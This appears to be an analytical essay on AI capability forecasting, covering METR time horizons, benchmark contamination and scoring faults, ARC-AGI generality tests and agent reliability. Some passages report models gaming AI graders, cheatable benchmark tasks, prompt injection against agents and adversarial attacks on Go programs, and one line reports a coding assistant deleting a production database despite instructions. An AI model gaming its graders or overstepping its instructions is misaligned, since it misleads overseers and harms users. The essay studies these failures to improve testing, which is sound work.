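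Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists some of the differences METR acknowledges between its test tasks and real work. Software scores every task, the AI doesn't have to work with anyone else, and few tasks involve scarce resources or a penalty for a single mistake. He also objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. He concludes that we can learn "almost nothing" from the measure about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

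This goes too far. The benchmark has correctly ranked models over several years, and OpenAI's agents improved a good deal on real tasks as the benchmark rose. But his criticism of the tasks is fair, and it gives a reason to expect performance on real work to differ from benchmark performance in growth rate as well as level. Epoch AI points out that the acceleration it found is concentrated in programming and mathematics, so messier work may not have sped up as much.

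### Whether the level or the growth conflicts with the forecasts

A constant gap between the benchmark and real work would only delay the forecasts. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would be about 18 months behind the benchmark. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

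The rough calculation above only partly supports him. If no tasks were hopeless, the 80% horizon grew so slowly from March to October that it would take about 19 months to double, while the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, which is not far from METR's trend. If a fifth of the tasks were hopeless, the doubling times fall to about six months at 80% and just under four at 50%. So the evidence for slow growth depends heavily on the choice of 80% and on how many failures had nothing to do with the agent's ability. The horizon's level conflicts with a literal reading of the benchmark much more clearly than its growth rate does.

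*AI 2027* never promised that reading, however. As Naam acknowledges, it used METR's way of measuring task length and warned that real work might look quite different. The fair test of its curve is therefore the benchmark itself, where the results are mixed. In an August 2025 discussion on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), one reader pointed out that the scenario's faster curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year, while the new GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes. He doubted that any model would reach eight times that in 2025, and Opus 4.5 later scored 27 minutes. But Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, only a few months late.

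The scenario's curve then rises much more steeply, because it assumes that each doubling takes less time than the one before. By Naam's account, it reaches tasks of several months by November 2026. Even one working month is about 160 hours, or 18 times his benchmark estimate of 8.8 hours. At METR's latest rate, models would need another 15 months to reach tasks of that length. Progress is therefore well behind the original scenario, even when measured by task length, though the scenario was meant as a fast case.

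The newer forecasts have a similar problem. Kokotajlo's requirement for an Automated Coder is a one-year horizon at 80% success, or about 2,000 working hours. Starting from 8.8 hours, the horizon has to double almost eight times, which takes until early 2029 at 3.6 months per doubling. Even if the doubling time halved immediately, it would take until about the start of 2028. Todd's chart, which uses Anthropic's index, puts the most powerful available models at 30 to 40 hours. If that is an 80% figure, the horizon reaches one year in the second half of 2028 at 3.6 months per doubling.

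Yet Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, is 2027. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to Mowshowitz. In 12 months, METR's trend would raise the benchmark horizon from 8.8 hours to a little over two working weeks. If OpenAI's real-work horizon grew as fast, it would go from 16 minutes to under three hours. The current trend alone would not be enough for forecasts this early to come true. They would also require something else, such as a rapid increase in how much AI speeds up its own development, or milestones that AI could reach with a horizon far shorter than one year. The evidence from Anthropic makes such an increase more plausible than it was a year ago, but it is not yet visible in the horizon data.

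OpenAI's series could provide a good test by May 2027. From March to October 2026, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose almost threefold for two-to-four-hour tasks and more than threefold for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Another seven months at that pace would bring the success rates to about 71% for the shorter tasks and 66% for the longer ones. If the rates instead level off near 50% while benchmark horizons keep doubling, and the mix of tasks hasn't become much harder, Naam will have been right that the gap is growing.

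## Testing generality: whether benchmark scores carry over to new tasks

Forecasts of general AI concern nearly all intellectual work, but a benchmark contains at most a few thousand selected tasks. A score is good evidence for such a forecast only if the model would do about as well on tasks its developer never prepared it for. The gap between benchmark scores and performance on other tasks can be large. OpenAI's agents, for example, finish much less of the company's own work than benchmark results suggest. Testers measure this gap by giving a model new tasks and comparing how far its score falls with how far people's scores fall on the same tasks.

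### Why a high score can mislead

Much of the text used to train language models comes from the web, where many test questions and their answers appear. If a question was in the training data, a model may recall the answer instead of working it out, a problem researchers call contamination. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable because its problems come from public software projects whose programmers have already published the fixes.

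Training can also fit a model to a test without including any of the test's questions. A developer can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles until it has learned the layout, the usual tricks and the kind of answer that scores well. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, warned that developers sometimes tune models for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real applications. They also reported that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from more than 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25% in under a year. That gain is compatible with their warning, because practice on exam questions can improve a model's other work while improving its exam scores much more.

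Most benchmarks also leave out work that software can't grade. Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement that automatic scoring limits the form an answer can take, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and less reliant on value judgements. Naam calls this a selection bias towards cut-and-dried problems.

The same bias affects training, since companies can most easily train models on work that software can grade. Scores on such work therefore probably overstate how good the models are at everything else.

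Finally, scoring errors can make a model look worse than it is as well as better, as happened with the best-known coding benchmark.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that programmers screened for fairness. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the set and said it was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. OpenAI examined 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that were missing from the instructions, such as the name of a particular function. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't in the instructions.

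That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full set. A system that could solve every problem but failed all the faulty tests would score about 84%.

OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. A model that can solve 80% of problems like these would score 67% if it failed every problem with a faulty test. If it also remembered the published repairs for half of the problems it would otherwise fail, it would score about 83%, because the published repair passes even a faulty test that was written to fit it. A newer model could therefore gain 16 points without being any better at programming, and near the top of the scale a real improvement might add almost nothing to the score.

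Other test-makers have found faults on a similar scale. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a new version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, after addressing errors in 42% of them. In January 2026 METR removed 15 of its original 170 time-horizon tasks and changed another 53, generally because a task's description was confusing, its scoring had errors, or a model could easily cheat on it.

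These corrections can favour either side, because a wrong answer key makes models look less able than they are, and a test they can cheat on makes them look more able. Forecasters who compare scores over several years should use the corrected version for every model, since switching versions partway through can look like a sudden change in progress.

### How to check whether a score carries over

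A good check changes the tasks in stages, so that testers can tell memory of particular questions from skill at a particular kind of question:

1. Use tasks that nobody has published, and keep them off the web afterwards.
2. Write new versions of old tasks, with the same difficulty but different content. If the score falls, the model probably remembered some of the old answers.
3. Change the type of task. A model that does well on new puzzles of a familiar type may still fail when it has to work out what the puzzle is.
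4. Give people the same old and new tasks, because the new ones may simply be harder.

Suppose a model's score falls from 90% to 60% on the new tasks, while people's scores fall from 85% to 75%. The people's 10-point drop suggests that harder tasks account for about 10 points of the model's 30-point drop, and the other 20 need another explanation. The people should be new to the tasks, or they will have the same advantage that testers are trying to remove from the model.

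For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, and checked that people found the two sets about equally hard. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and models more likely to reproduce the old questions tended to lose more. The leading models of the time lost little. In school arithmetic, the only subject the study tested, contamination (training on the test questions) was therefore real but explained only a small part of the leading models' scores.

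SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in 2025, includes private commercial code as well as public projects. GPT-5 scored about 75% on the older SWE-bench Verified, but about 23% on SWE-bench Pro's public problems and about 15% on its commercial ones. The drop from Verified to Pro's public problems mostly reflects longer and harder problems, so the drop from public to commercial problems is a better test of whether skill carries over to unpublished code. But the commercial problems may also be harder, and only human results on both sets could show how much of the drop is due to difficulty. SWE-bench Pro also needs the same kind of audit as Verified, because using private code doesn't guarantee sound scoring.

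Unpublished tasks are hard to keep secret. To test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, testers have to send the developer the questions and trust it not to train on them. The safest approach is to use each set of questions once for an important result and then replace it.

The number of tasks also matters. If a model passes every one of *n* new tasks, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, using the usual 95% limit. For example, a model that passes 30 tasks in a row could still fail one task in ten. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, which fits this rule. Diverse tasks are harder to produce, but they are needed because 300 versions of one puzzle could all miss the kind of task that the model fails in actual use.

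Broken tasks can invalidate an estimate of a model's 99% time horizon, the length of task it can complete 99% of the time. If 2% of the tasks are broken, no model can score above 98%, and METR points out that it would then estimate a 99% horizon of zero for every model, however good.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI tests AI on unfamiliar problems. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he argued that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently and that a system can score highly on one skill through practice alone. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle uses a different rule, so remembering old answers should help little.

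The second version keeps the grids but uses puzzles in which several rules interact or a rule depends on its context. The third replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions, so players have to work out both the goal and how to reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, now runs the series and checks the main results.

| Version | Early AI scores | Later AI scores |
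|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% for GPT-3 in 2020; 5% for GPT-4o in 2024 | 87.5% for an early version of OpenAI's o3 in December 2024; 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 0% for plain language models; low single digits for reasoning models | 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026; 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September |

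The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, and Astra scored 99.9% with one that uses features designed by OpenAI.

Human results help show whether a model scores lower on a new benchmark simply because the puzzles are harder. *H-ARC* (2024), by LeGris, Vong and colleagues, found that people solved an average of 64% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation reported an average of 60% for the people who tried ARC-AGI-2. The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 53% on the first version and about 3% on the second. The comparison is rough because the two groups of people were different, and so were some of the puzzles. But people's average fell by only about four points, so harder puzzles can't easily explain the model's 50-point fall.

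On one reading, this shows that o3's ability was much narrower than its score on the first version implied. OpenAI had trained the early o3 on 75% of the public practice puzzles. The rules allowed this, since the practice set is meant for training, but it means that the format was not new to the model. It does not seem to be new to later models either. In its review of the 2025 competition, the foundation noted that Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning used the correct names for the puzzles' colours, although the testers had given it only numbers and had not mentioned ARC. This strongly suggests that the training data included ARC puzzles.

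On the other reading, the gaps matter less than how fast they close. The first version lasted about five years and the second 11 months. On the third, the best score on the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in just over five months. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, describes the same pattern across many tests, with researchers now finding it hard to build a benchmark that lasts. He argues that this is unlikely to be purely a measurement artefact, because practical uses of AI grew quickly at the same time. FrontierMath has since followed a similar course. The best score on its hardest tier rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, though the second figure is for the corrected set of problems.

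The near-zero scores at launch are weaker evidence of narrowness than they appear. They are low partly because the designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI. Scores would probably fall much less on a random sample of new tasks. The third version's scoring also heavily penalizes extra actions. At launch, the foundation divided a person's number of actions by the system's and squared the result, so a system that needed ten times as many actions as a person earned 1% of the credit for a level. A model could therefore finish some levels and still score almost nothing.

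The later scores don't prove general ability either, because developers can work on a test once it is public. The most informative score comes from a model that a company finished training before anyone there had seen the new format. These scores show no clear improvement across the series, since the best AI scored in the low single digits or below when each version came out. If a fourth version came out and an existing model scored 40% on the first day, that would be much better evidence of growing generality than another rapid climb from zero.

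Which result matters depends on the forecast. A company that wants to replace a researcher needs a system that can handle unfamiliar problems as they come up, and it can't wait five months for the next model. But someone forecasting what AI will do in 2028 can reasonably expect developers to have closed many of today's gaps by then, provided the developers know about them and can measure success.

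### Work that software can't grade

METR added judgement tasks to its November 2026 update because of the last condition. In one, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score the designs. In another, models score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, drawing on *MIT Technology Review*, reports that models scored the arguments less well than people did and that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

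These tasks test an ability that forecasts of automated AI research depend on. Designing an evaluation involves deciding what is worth measuring and foreseeing how a model might cheat, and nobody can quickly check whether the choice was right. This takes something like the research taste that Agent-3 lacks in *AI 2027*. A model without it still needs a person to choose its experiments.

Accounts of the evaluation-design result conflict. The Newsroom America report also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 perform "borderline above the bar", in METR's words, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, says that no model cleared the bar, which is hard to reconcile with "borderline above" and carries less weight than METR's own phrase. If METR's bar is lower than actual usefulness, a model could clear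 it with a design that is good enough to discuss but not good enough for METR to spend weeks building. The results are consistent with a large improvement within a year that has not yet produced a design METR's staff would want to use.

The significance of "not one" depends on how often people succeed. If METR's staff reject 80% of the evaluations that human researchers propose, then ten human proposals would all be rejected about 11% of the time. Ten rejections would therefore be only weak evidence that a model was worse than people. A fairer test would mix human and AI designs, hide who wrote them, and have several people score each one. The philosophical task has the advantage that the report compares the models with human performance.

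METR had already used a test of this kind two months earlier, when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release (METR, 2026). One of the five tasks in that evaluation, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, draws on a dataset of arguments that people had rated, and is probably the philosophical task in the November update. Another was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Speedrun entries can be compared by how long they take to reach a target score, but the quality of an argument is a matter of judgement, and experts disagree. If a model matches experts' average rating poorly, testers also need to know how well individual experts match that average.

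Models have continued to improve at work that software can check. Faisal reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This contrasts sharply with the evaluation designs, though the two results aren't on the same scale, and a week-long task with a clear goal is still valuable. Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work, and said much more research was needed. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on open-ended tasks to remain hard to establish. Kinniment and colleagues also say in the update's title that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

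Human graders are slow and expensive, so testers may want to use AI graders. This gives models a new way to score well without doing good work. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the newest Astra model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is a commentator's impression, not a controlled test, but if he is right, an AI-graded test of judgement could show a large improvement that users would never notice. Testers should have people regrade a random sample and check whether the model still leads.

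Even the judgement tasks leave out some important work. METR notes that most jobs that take people months require teamwork, which its time-horizon tasks don't include. A model with a horizon of several months on solitary tasks might still be poor at persuading a colleague, dividing work among a team or noticing that a customer's needs have changed.

### What a capability index can show

A capability index seems to avoid the weakness of any single benchmark. It combines scores from several benchmarks, so one contaminated benchmark has less influence on the result. If models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in programming and science, the index can summarise much of the difference between models in one number and roughly predict how a model will do on another test of a similar kind.

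The mathematics shows where this stops. For its index of mathematics tests, Epoch AI used this formula for the chance *P* that a model answers a question correctly:

*P* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, so a model has an even chance of answering correctly when the two are equal. The discrimination *a* is how strongly success on the question depends on the ability the index measures. Researchers estimate all three from the models' answers.

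Suppose a new model's ability rises from 0 to 2. On a question with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, its chance of success goes from 50% to 88%. If *a* is only 0.1, the same improvement takes it from 50% to 55%. If *a* is 1 but the question is much harder, with *b* = 6, the chance goes from 0.2% to 1.8%. For work that nobody has tested, both *a* and *b* are unknown, so the rise in the index could mean a large improvement at that work or almost none.

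Scores on different tests can rise together without reflecting one underlying ability. Companies may be training models for all the popular tests at once, and newer models are usually built with more computing power. Almost any two tests will then appear related if researchers compare models from 2023 with models from 2026. Comparing models of about the same age is a stricter check. If the best model at mathematics among those models is also usually the best at planning a project, there is more reason to think the two abilities are connected.

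In Epoch AI's study of acceleration, the only measure that did not speed up was an index built from WeirdML, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained their models for such restricted conditions. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration. Still, this result is what one would expect if recent training has helped most with the kinds of tasks that companies train their models on.

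The choice of tasks also affects how far apart two models appear. On METR's original task set, GPT-5's time horizon was 16 times that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4. On the revised set, it was 59 times as long, because GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% and the older model's fell by 57%. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The seven models in its table with scores on both sets stayed in the same order. This is partly because the two sets share many tasks, but it also suggests that benchmarks are better for ranking models than for measuring how many times better one is than another.

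In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus made a related objection when Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours on METR's chart. He wrote that the chart covers software tasks and doesn't show that the model could do most things a person can do in that time. His example was watching a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and discussing the plot sensibly. He is right that the chart covers a limited range of tasks, but that isn't evidence that the model would fail his film test. An unreleased film would make a good held-out task because no review or summary could be in the training data, and people who had just watched it could provide the human comparison.

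Researchers can check an index in a similar way before anyone uses it to support a forecast. They would leave out every test of one kind, such as those involving video or long negotiations, calculate the index from the rest, and use it to predict each model's results on the tests they left out. Good predictions would make it more reasonable to extend the index to that kind of work. If the predictions failed, the forecaster would need direct tests of that work, even if the index had risen every month for years.

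## Testing robustness: repeated runs, altered inputs and adversaries

Even a system that handles new kinds of task may fail at something it did correctly yesterday. Testers can look for such failures by repeating the task, changing details that shouldn't matter, or having an opponent search for ways to make the system fail. Repeating tasks matters most for forecasts that AI will work unattended, since nobody will be there to catch occasional failures. Changing small details matters for forecasts that AI will do ordinary office work, where people phrase the same request in many ways and software changes from month to month. Attacks matter for forecasts that AI will handle money, security or negotiations, because other people gain when it makes a mistake. They matter less for a forecast that AI will speed up research inside its developer's own lab, where few people are trying to trick it.

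### What an average success rate hides

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may still be too unreliable to work alone. If its runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds in eight runs out of eight is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

| Success rate per run | 8 successes in 8 runs | 50 successes in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 43% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 92% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

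To have a 90% chance of succeeding in all eight runs, the agent would need to succeed about 98.7% of the time, failing about once in 76 runs instead of once in ten.

Treating repeated runs of a task as independent is a big assumption. One agent might have an independent 10% chance of failing on each run of any task, while another always fails the same 10% of tasks and always completes the rest. Both average 90%, but if each repeats a randomly chosen task eight times, the first has a 43% chance of succeeding every time and the second has a 90% chance. The second agent is also much easier to work with, because its users can learn which tasks not to give it. Testers can't tell the two apart unless they run each task several times.

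Repetition can also help an agent when software can check the result, because a company can run the agent five times and keep an attempt that passes. Even an agent that succeeds in only 50% of runs will succeed at least once in five runs 97% of the time. Researchers therefore distinguish pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* runs, from pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. Someone forecasting mathematical discoveries can reasonably use pass@k, because a proof checker rejects the failures. A company whose agent issues refunds needs pass^k, because a wrong refund goes out before anyone checks it.

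According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it launched in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions in AA-AnalystAgent correctly on all five attempts. The benchmark tests whether a model can find the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports. If every question were equally hard, the model would need a success rate of 91% per attempt to get this result. But its average could be as low as 62.5% if it got the remaining questions wrong every time, or as high as 92.5% if it got each of them right four times out of five. Readers need both the average and the all-five figure to distinguish these cases.

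### A constant rate of failure

The same arithmetic might explain why agents fail more often at long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, treats a task as a chain of steps, any of which can end the attempt. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, counted in the time a person would need. Its chance of success is then:

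*P* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8/ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. If the rule held, it would suggest that agents are bad at recovering from their own mistakes.

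The best model in Ord's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came fairly close to 0.32. The ratio then fell from model to model until Claude Opus 4.5, before returning to 0.25 with Claude Mythos Preview:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
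| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 hours | about 4 hours | 0.25 |

METR measured the first four models on its original tasks and Mythos Preview on the task set it revised in January 2026. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, as quoted by tdo. Marcus gives the 16-hour figure and Naam gives the four-hour figure.

Opus 4.5 could do much longer tasks than GPT-5 at 50% success but hardly any longer at 80%. Ord's rule would have put its 80% horizon at 93 minutes. Mythos Preview later had an 80% horizon almost nine times as long as Opus 4.5's, so whatever held Opus 4.5 back doesn't look like a lasting barrier. But METR's revised tasks couldn't measure horizons much beyond 16 hours, so Mythos Preview's true 50% horizon may be longer, and the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon lower.

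Some of the drop for Opus 4.5 may be noise. The Decoder reports that the upper limit on its 50% horizon was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. The 80% horizon is also uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for them. A small change in a model's success rate can therefore move its 80% horizon by many minutes within that range, which includes the first four 80% horizons in the table.

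### Why the constant rate was wrong

Ord has since given up the constant rate. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds one number, *k*, to the formula:

*P* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is the old rule. When *k* is below 1, the risk of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that *k* was significantly below 1 for every model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With a *k* of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 the ratio is 0.09, which would require a *k* of about 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate for that model was close to those for other agents. Ord is puzzled by this and thinks noise may be the reason.

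OpenAI's results on its own research tasks also conflict with a constant failure rate. Its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026. At a constant rate, they would complete 21% (46% squared) of tasks twice as long, but OpenAI reports 35%.

A falling failure rate could mean that an agent which gets through the early steps has understood the task and can correct later slips. But it could also come from mixing easy and hard kinds of task, as Ord pointed out in his original paper. For example, an agent might have a constant failure rate within each kind of task, with a 50% horizon of half an hour on half of the tasks and 30 hours on the rest. Over the whole set, its 80% horizon would be about 22 minutes and its 50% horizon about 2.2 hours, a ratio of 0.16. So a low ratio may just mean that a model is very good at some kinds of work and poor at others of the same length.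 Testers could check for this by calculating separate horizons for each kind of task.

As long as the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon holds, requiring 80% success only delays a forecast. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR most recently estimated, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about six months after the 50% horizon when the ratio is 0.32, and about a year after when it is 0.09. This partly answers Marcus's objection that a graph requiring only 50% success doesn't address reliability at all, though he is right that 50% is a low standard.

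Estimates for much stricter success standards depend heavily on the choice of curve. Hamilton's formula and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", so nobody can tell from these data when AI will reach the 99% success rate that much useful work needs.

The difference between people and agents also matters for forecasts about long projects. If a person and an agent have the same 50% horizon, Hamilton's values of *k* imply that the person succeeds on 22% of tasks eight times as long as that horizon, and the agent on 9%. On tasks an eighth as long, the agent succeeds 82% of the time and the person 73%. The 22% figure fits METR's results for people, who completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. A constant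 failure rate would have given 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which by his own formula is the figure for six hours.) People's success may decline more slowly because they are better at noticing and repairing their mistakes. But METR also pooled people of different ability, which slows the decline in the same way as mixing tasks does.

### Reworded requests and broken tools

METR's horizons average over many tasks, so they can't show whether a model would repeat its successes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. The models were tested on GAIA, which has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service, including changes to flight bookings.

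They ran every task five times, with the models' randomness setting at zero where the developer allowed it. They also reworded each set of instructions five ways without changing the meaning, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details such as date formats and the order of database fields.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, although the models became much more accurate. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many did worse when only the wording of the request changed. This is odd because a person who can work around a failing website would easily recognise that "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" are the same request. The newest models handled rewording modestly better.

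The consistency score for each task is (2*p* − 1)^2, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. If an older model fails all five runs of a task and a newer one passes three, the older model scores 1 and the newer one 0.04, though most users would prefer the newer model. This may partly explain why smaller models often scored as well as larger ones or better. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger models can do a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

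Consistency also has to rise as a model approaches a perfect score. A model that averages 99% can't score below 0.96 on consistency, however its failures are spread. The small gains are therefore good evidence that reliability lagged behind accuracy up to mid-2026, but weak evidence that it will continue to.

Rabanser and colleagues also asked the agents to rate their own confidence after each task. Calibration has improved noticeably, meaning that agents now succeed at closer to 80% of the tasks they rate at 80%, for example. But on GAIA the agents have not become noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest are worse. An agent that succeeds at 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor can't use its ratings to decide which results to check. For a forecast of unattended work, the ability to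 tell successes from failures may matter as much as the success rate, because an agent that can recognise its failures can pass those tasks to a person.

Failures also vary in severity. The newest models broke the rules of the customer-service test much less often than older ones, and most violations were minor or moderate. The most common were wrong charges and refunds. But serious failures happen outside the test. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and one such accident can outweigh the benefits of hundreds of successes. Time horizons hardly reflect this harm because, as Witkin notes, few of METR's tasks penalize mistakes.

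Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because the other 24 contained errors, so a single task is worth almost four percentage points. They tried only one harness per benchmark, and another might have made the agents more reliable. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, and if it sometimes changed the meaning, the models look more fragile than they are. The models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the results could already be out of date for the best systems.

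### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

An adversary searches for failures that random variation and rewording would turn up only by chance. The clearest case comes from the board game Go, where programs had for years been far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

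The attacker wins by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, not by playing Go well. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late to save the stones. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Human experts could learn it and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. Ordinary matches might never have revealed the weakness, because strong players have no reason to play that way.

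Wang and colleagues found that the weakness remained in versions of KataGo trained specifically to resist the attack. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues tried three kinds of defence, including repeated rounds of such training, and newly trained attackers still beat all of them. A system that resists a known attack may therefore be no safer than before. Testers should train or hire a new attacker after each fix and record how much effort the attacker needs to succeed.

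The Go attacker could practise against KataGo without limit, which a dishonest customer may not be able to do with a commercial system. But anyone can try a public product many times, and a trick with a 1 in 1,000 chance of working on each try has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 independent tries. Agents that read web pages and email also face prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text for the agent to follow. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left attacks out of their study, so an agent could get a high robustness score in it and still be easy to hijack.

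Companies can also create an adversary by accident. When they train a model to score well with an AI grader, they reward any answer the grader overrates, much as the Go attacker's training rewarded anything that made KataGo blunder. If Zvi is right that GPT-6.2 Astra is good at getting high scores from such graders, adversarial testing matters even for research inside a lab, because the company may be relying on AI graders to judge its agents' results.

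### Shallow competence or uneven ability

Sceptics think that if a model solves a problem but fails when someone rewords it, the model never understood the problem. Marcus calls reliability "the key problem" with generative AI. Zvi, who is not a sceptic about AI progress, thought models had stopped misjudging what users want until GPT-6.2 Astra did it.

The Go program KataGo had a weakness that a person could learn to exploit, yet it was far stronger than people at normal Go. The forecast that programs would outplay the best people was correct despite this weakness, but it would have been wrong to forecast that no person could beat them. Average performance matters more for most economic forecasts, but a bank would care a great deal about a weakness that someone could exploit.

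METR's skilled human testers also failed some of its tasks, and ErnestScribbler found that counting those failures raises the models' time horizons. But Rabanser and colleagues compared models only with one another, so their results can't show whether people would be much more consistent. A study could test this by giving similar groups of workers different wordings of the same request. Asking one person to do the same task five times wouldn't work, because people remember what they did.

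Even if people and AI erred equally often, a trick that works on one copy of a model would probably work on all of them, while a fraud that fools one clerk may fail with the next. Shared blind spots also make checking less effective. Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1%, but two copies with the same blind spots will still miss 10%. The company in *AI 2027* has 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which would catch far fewer of each other's mistakes than 200,000 independent reviewers would.

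Models do seem to be quickly becoming more reliable on tasks of a fixed length. According to METR's curves, Opus 4.5 completed 80% of tasks that take a person 27 minutes. The horizons in the table imply that Mythos Preview would complete about 97% of them, which cuts failures from one in five to about one in 37. The comparison is rough because the two models faced different sets of tasks, but it makes a stall in reliability look unlikely, at least for short software tasks with clear goals. The Princeton results for GAIA are stronger evidence for the sceptics' view, because they cover more open-ended work.

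The sceptics' case would be stronger if the gap between average scores and all-five scores grew, if rewording lowered new models' scores much more than people's, or if each repaired model fell to a new version of the same attack as easily as before. The opposite view would be stronger if new models lost no more than people do on rewordings their developers had never seen, and if fresh attackers needed far more attempts after each repair. A developer could fake the rewording result by training on reworded versions of a public benchmark, so outside testers would have to write the new wordings themselves and keep them private until the test.

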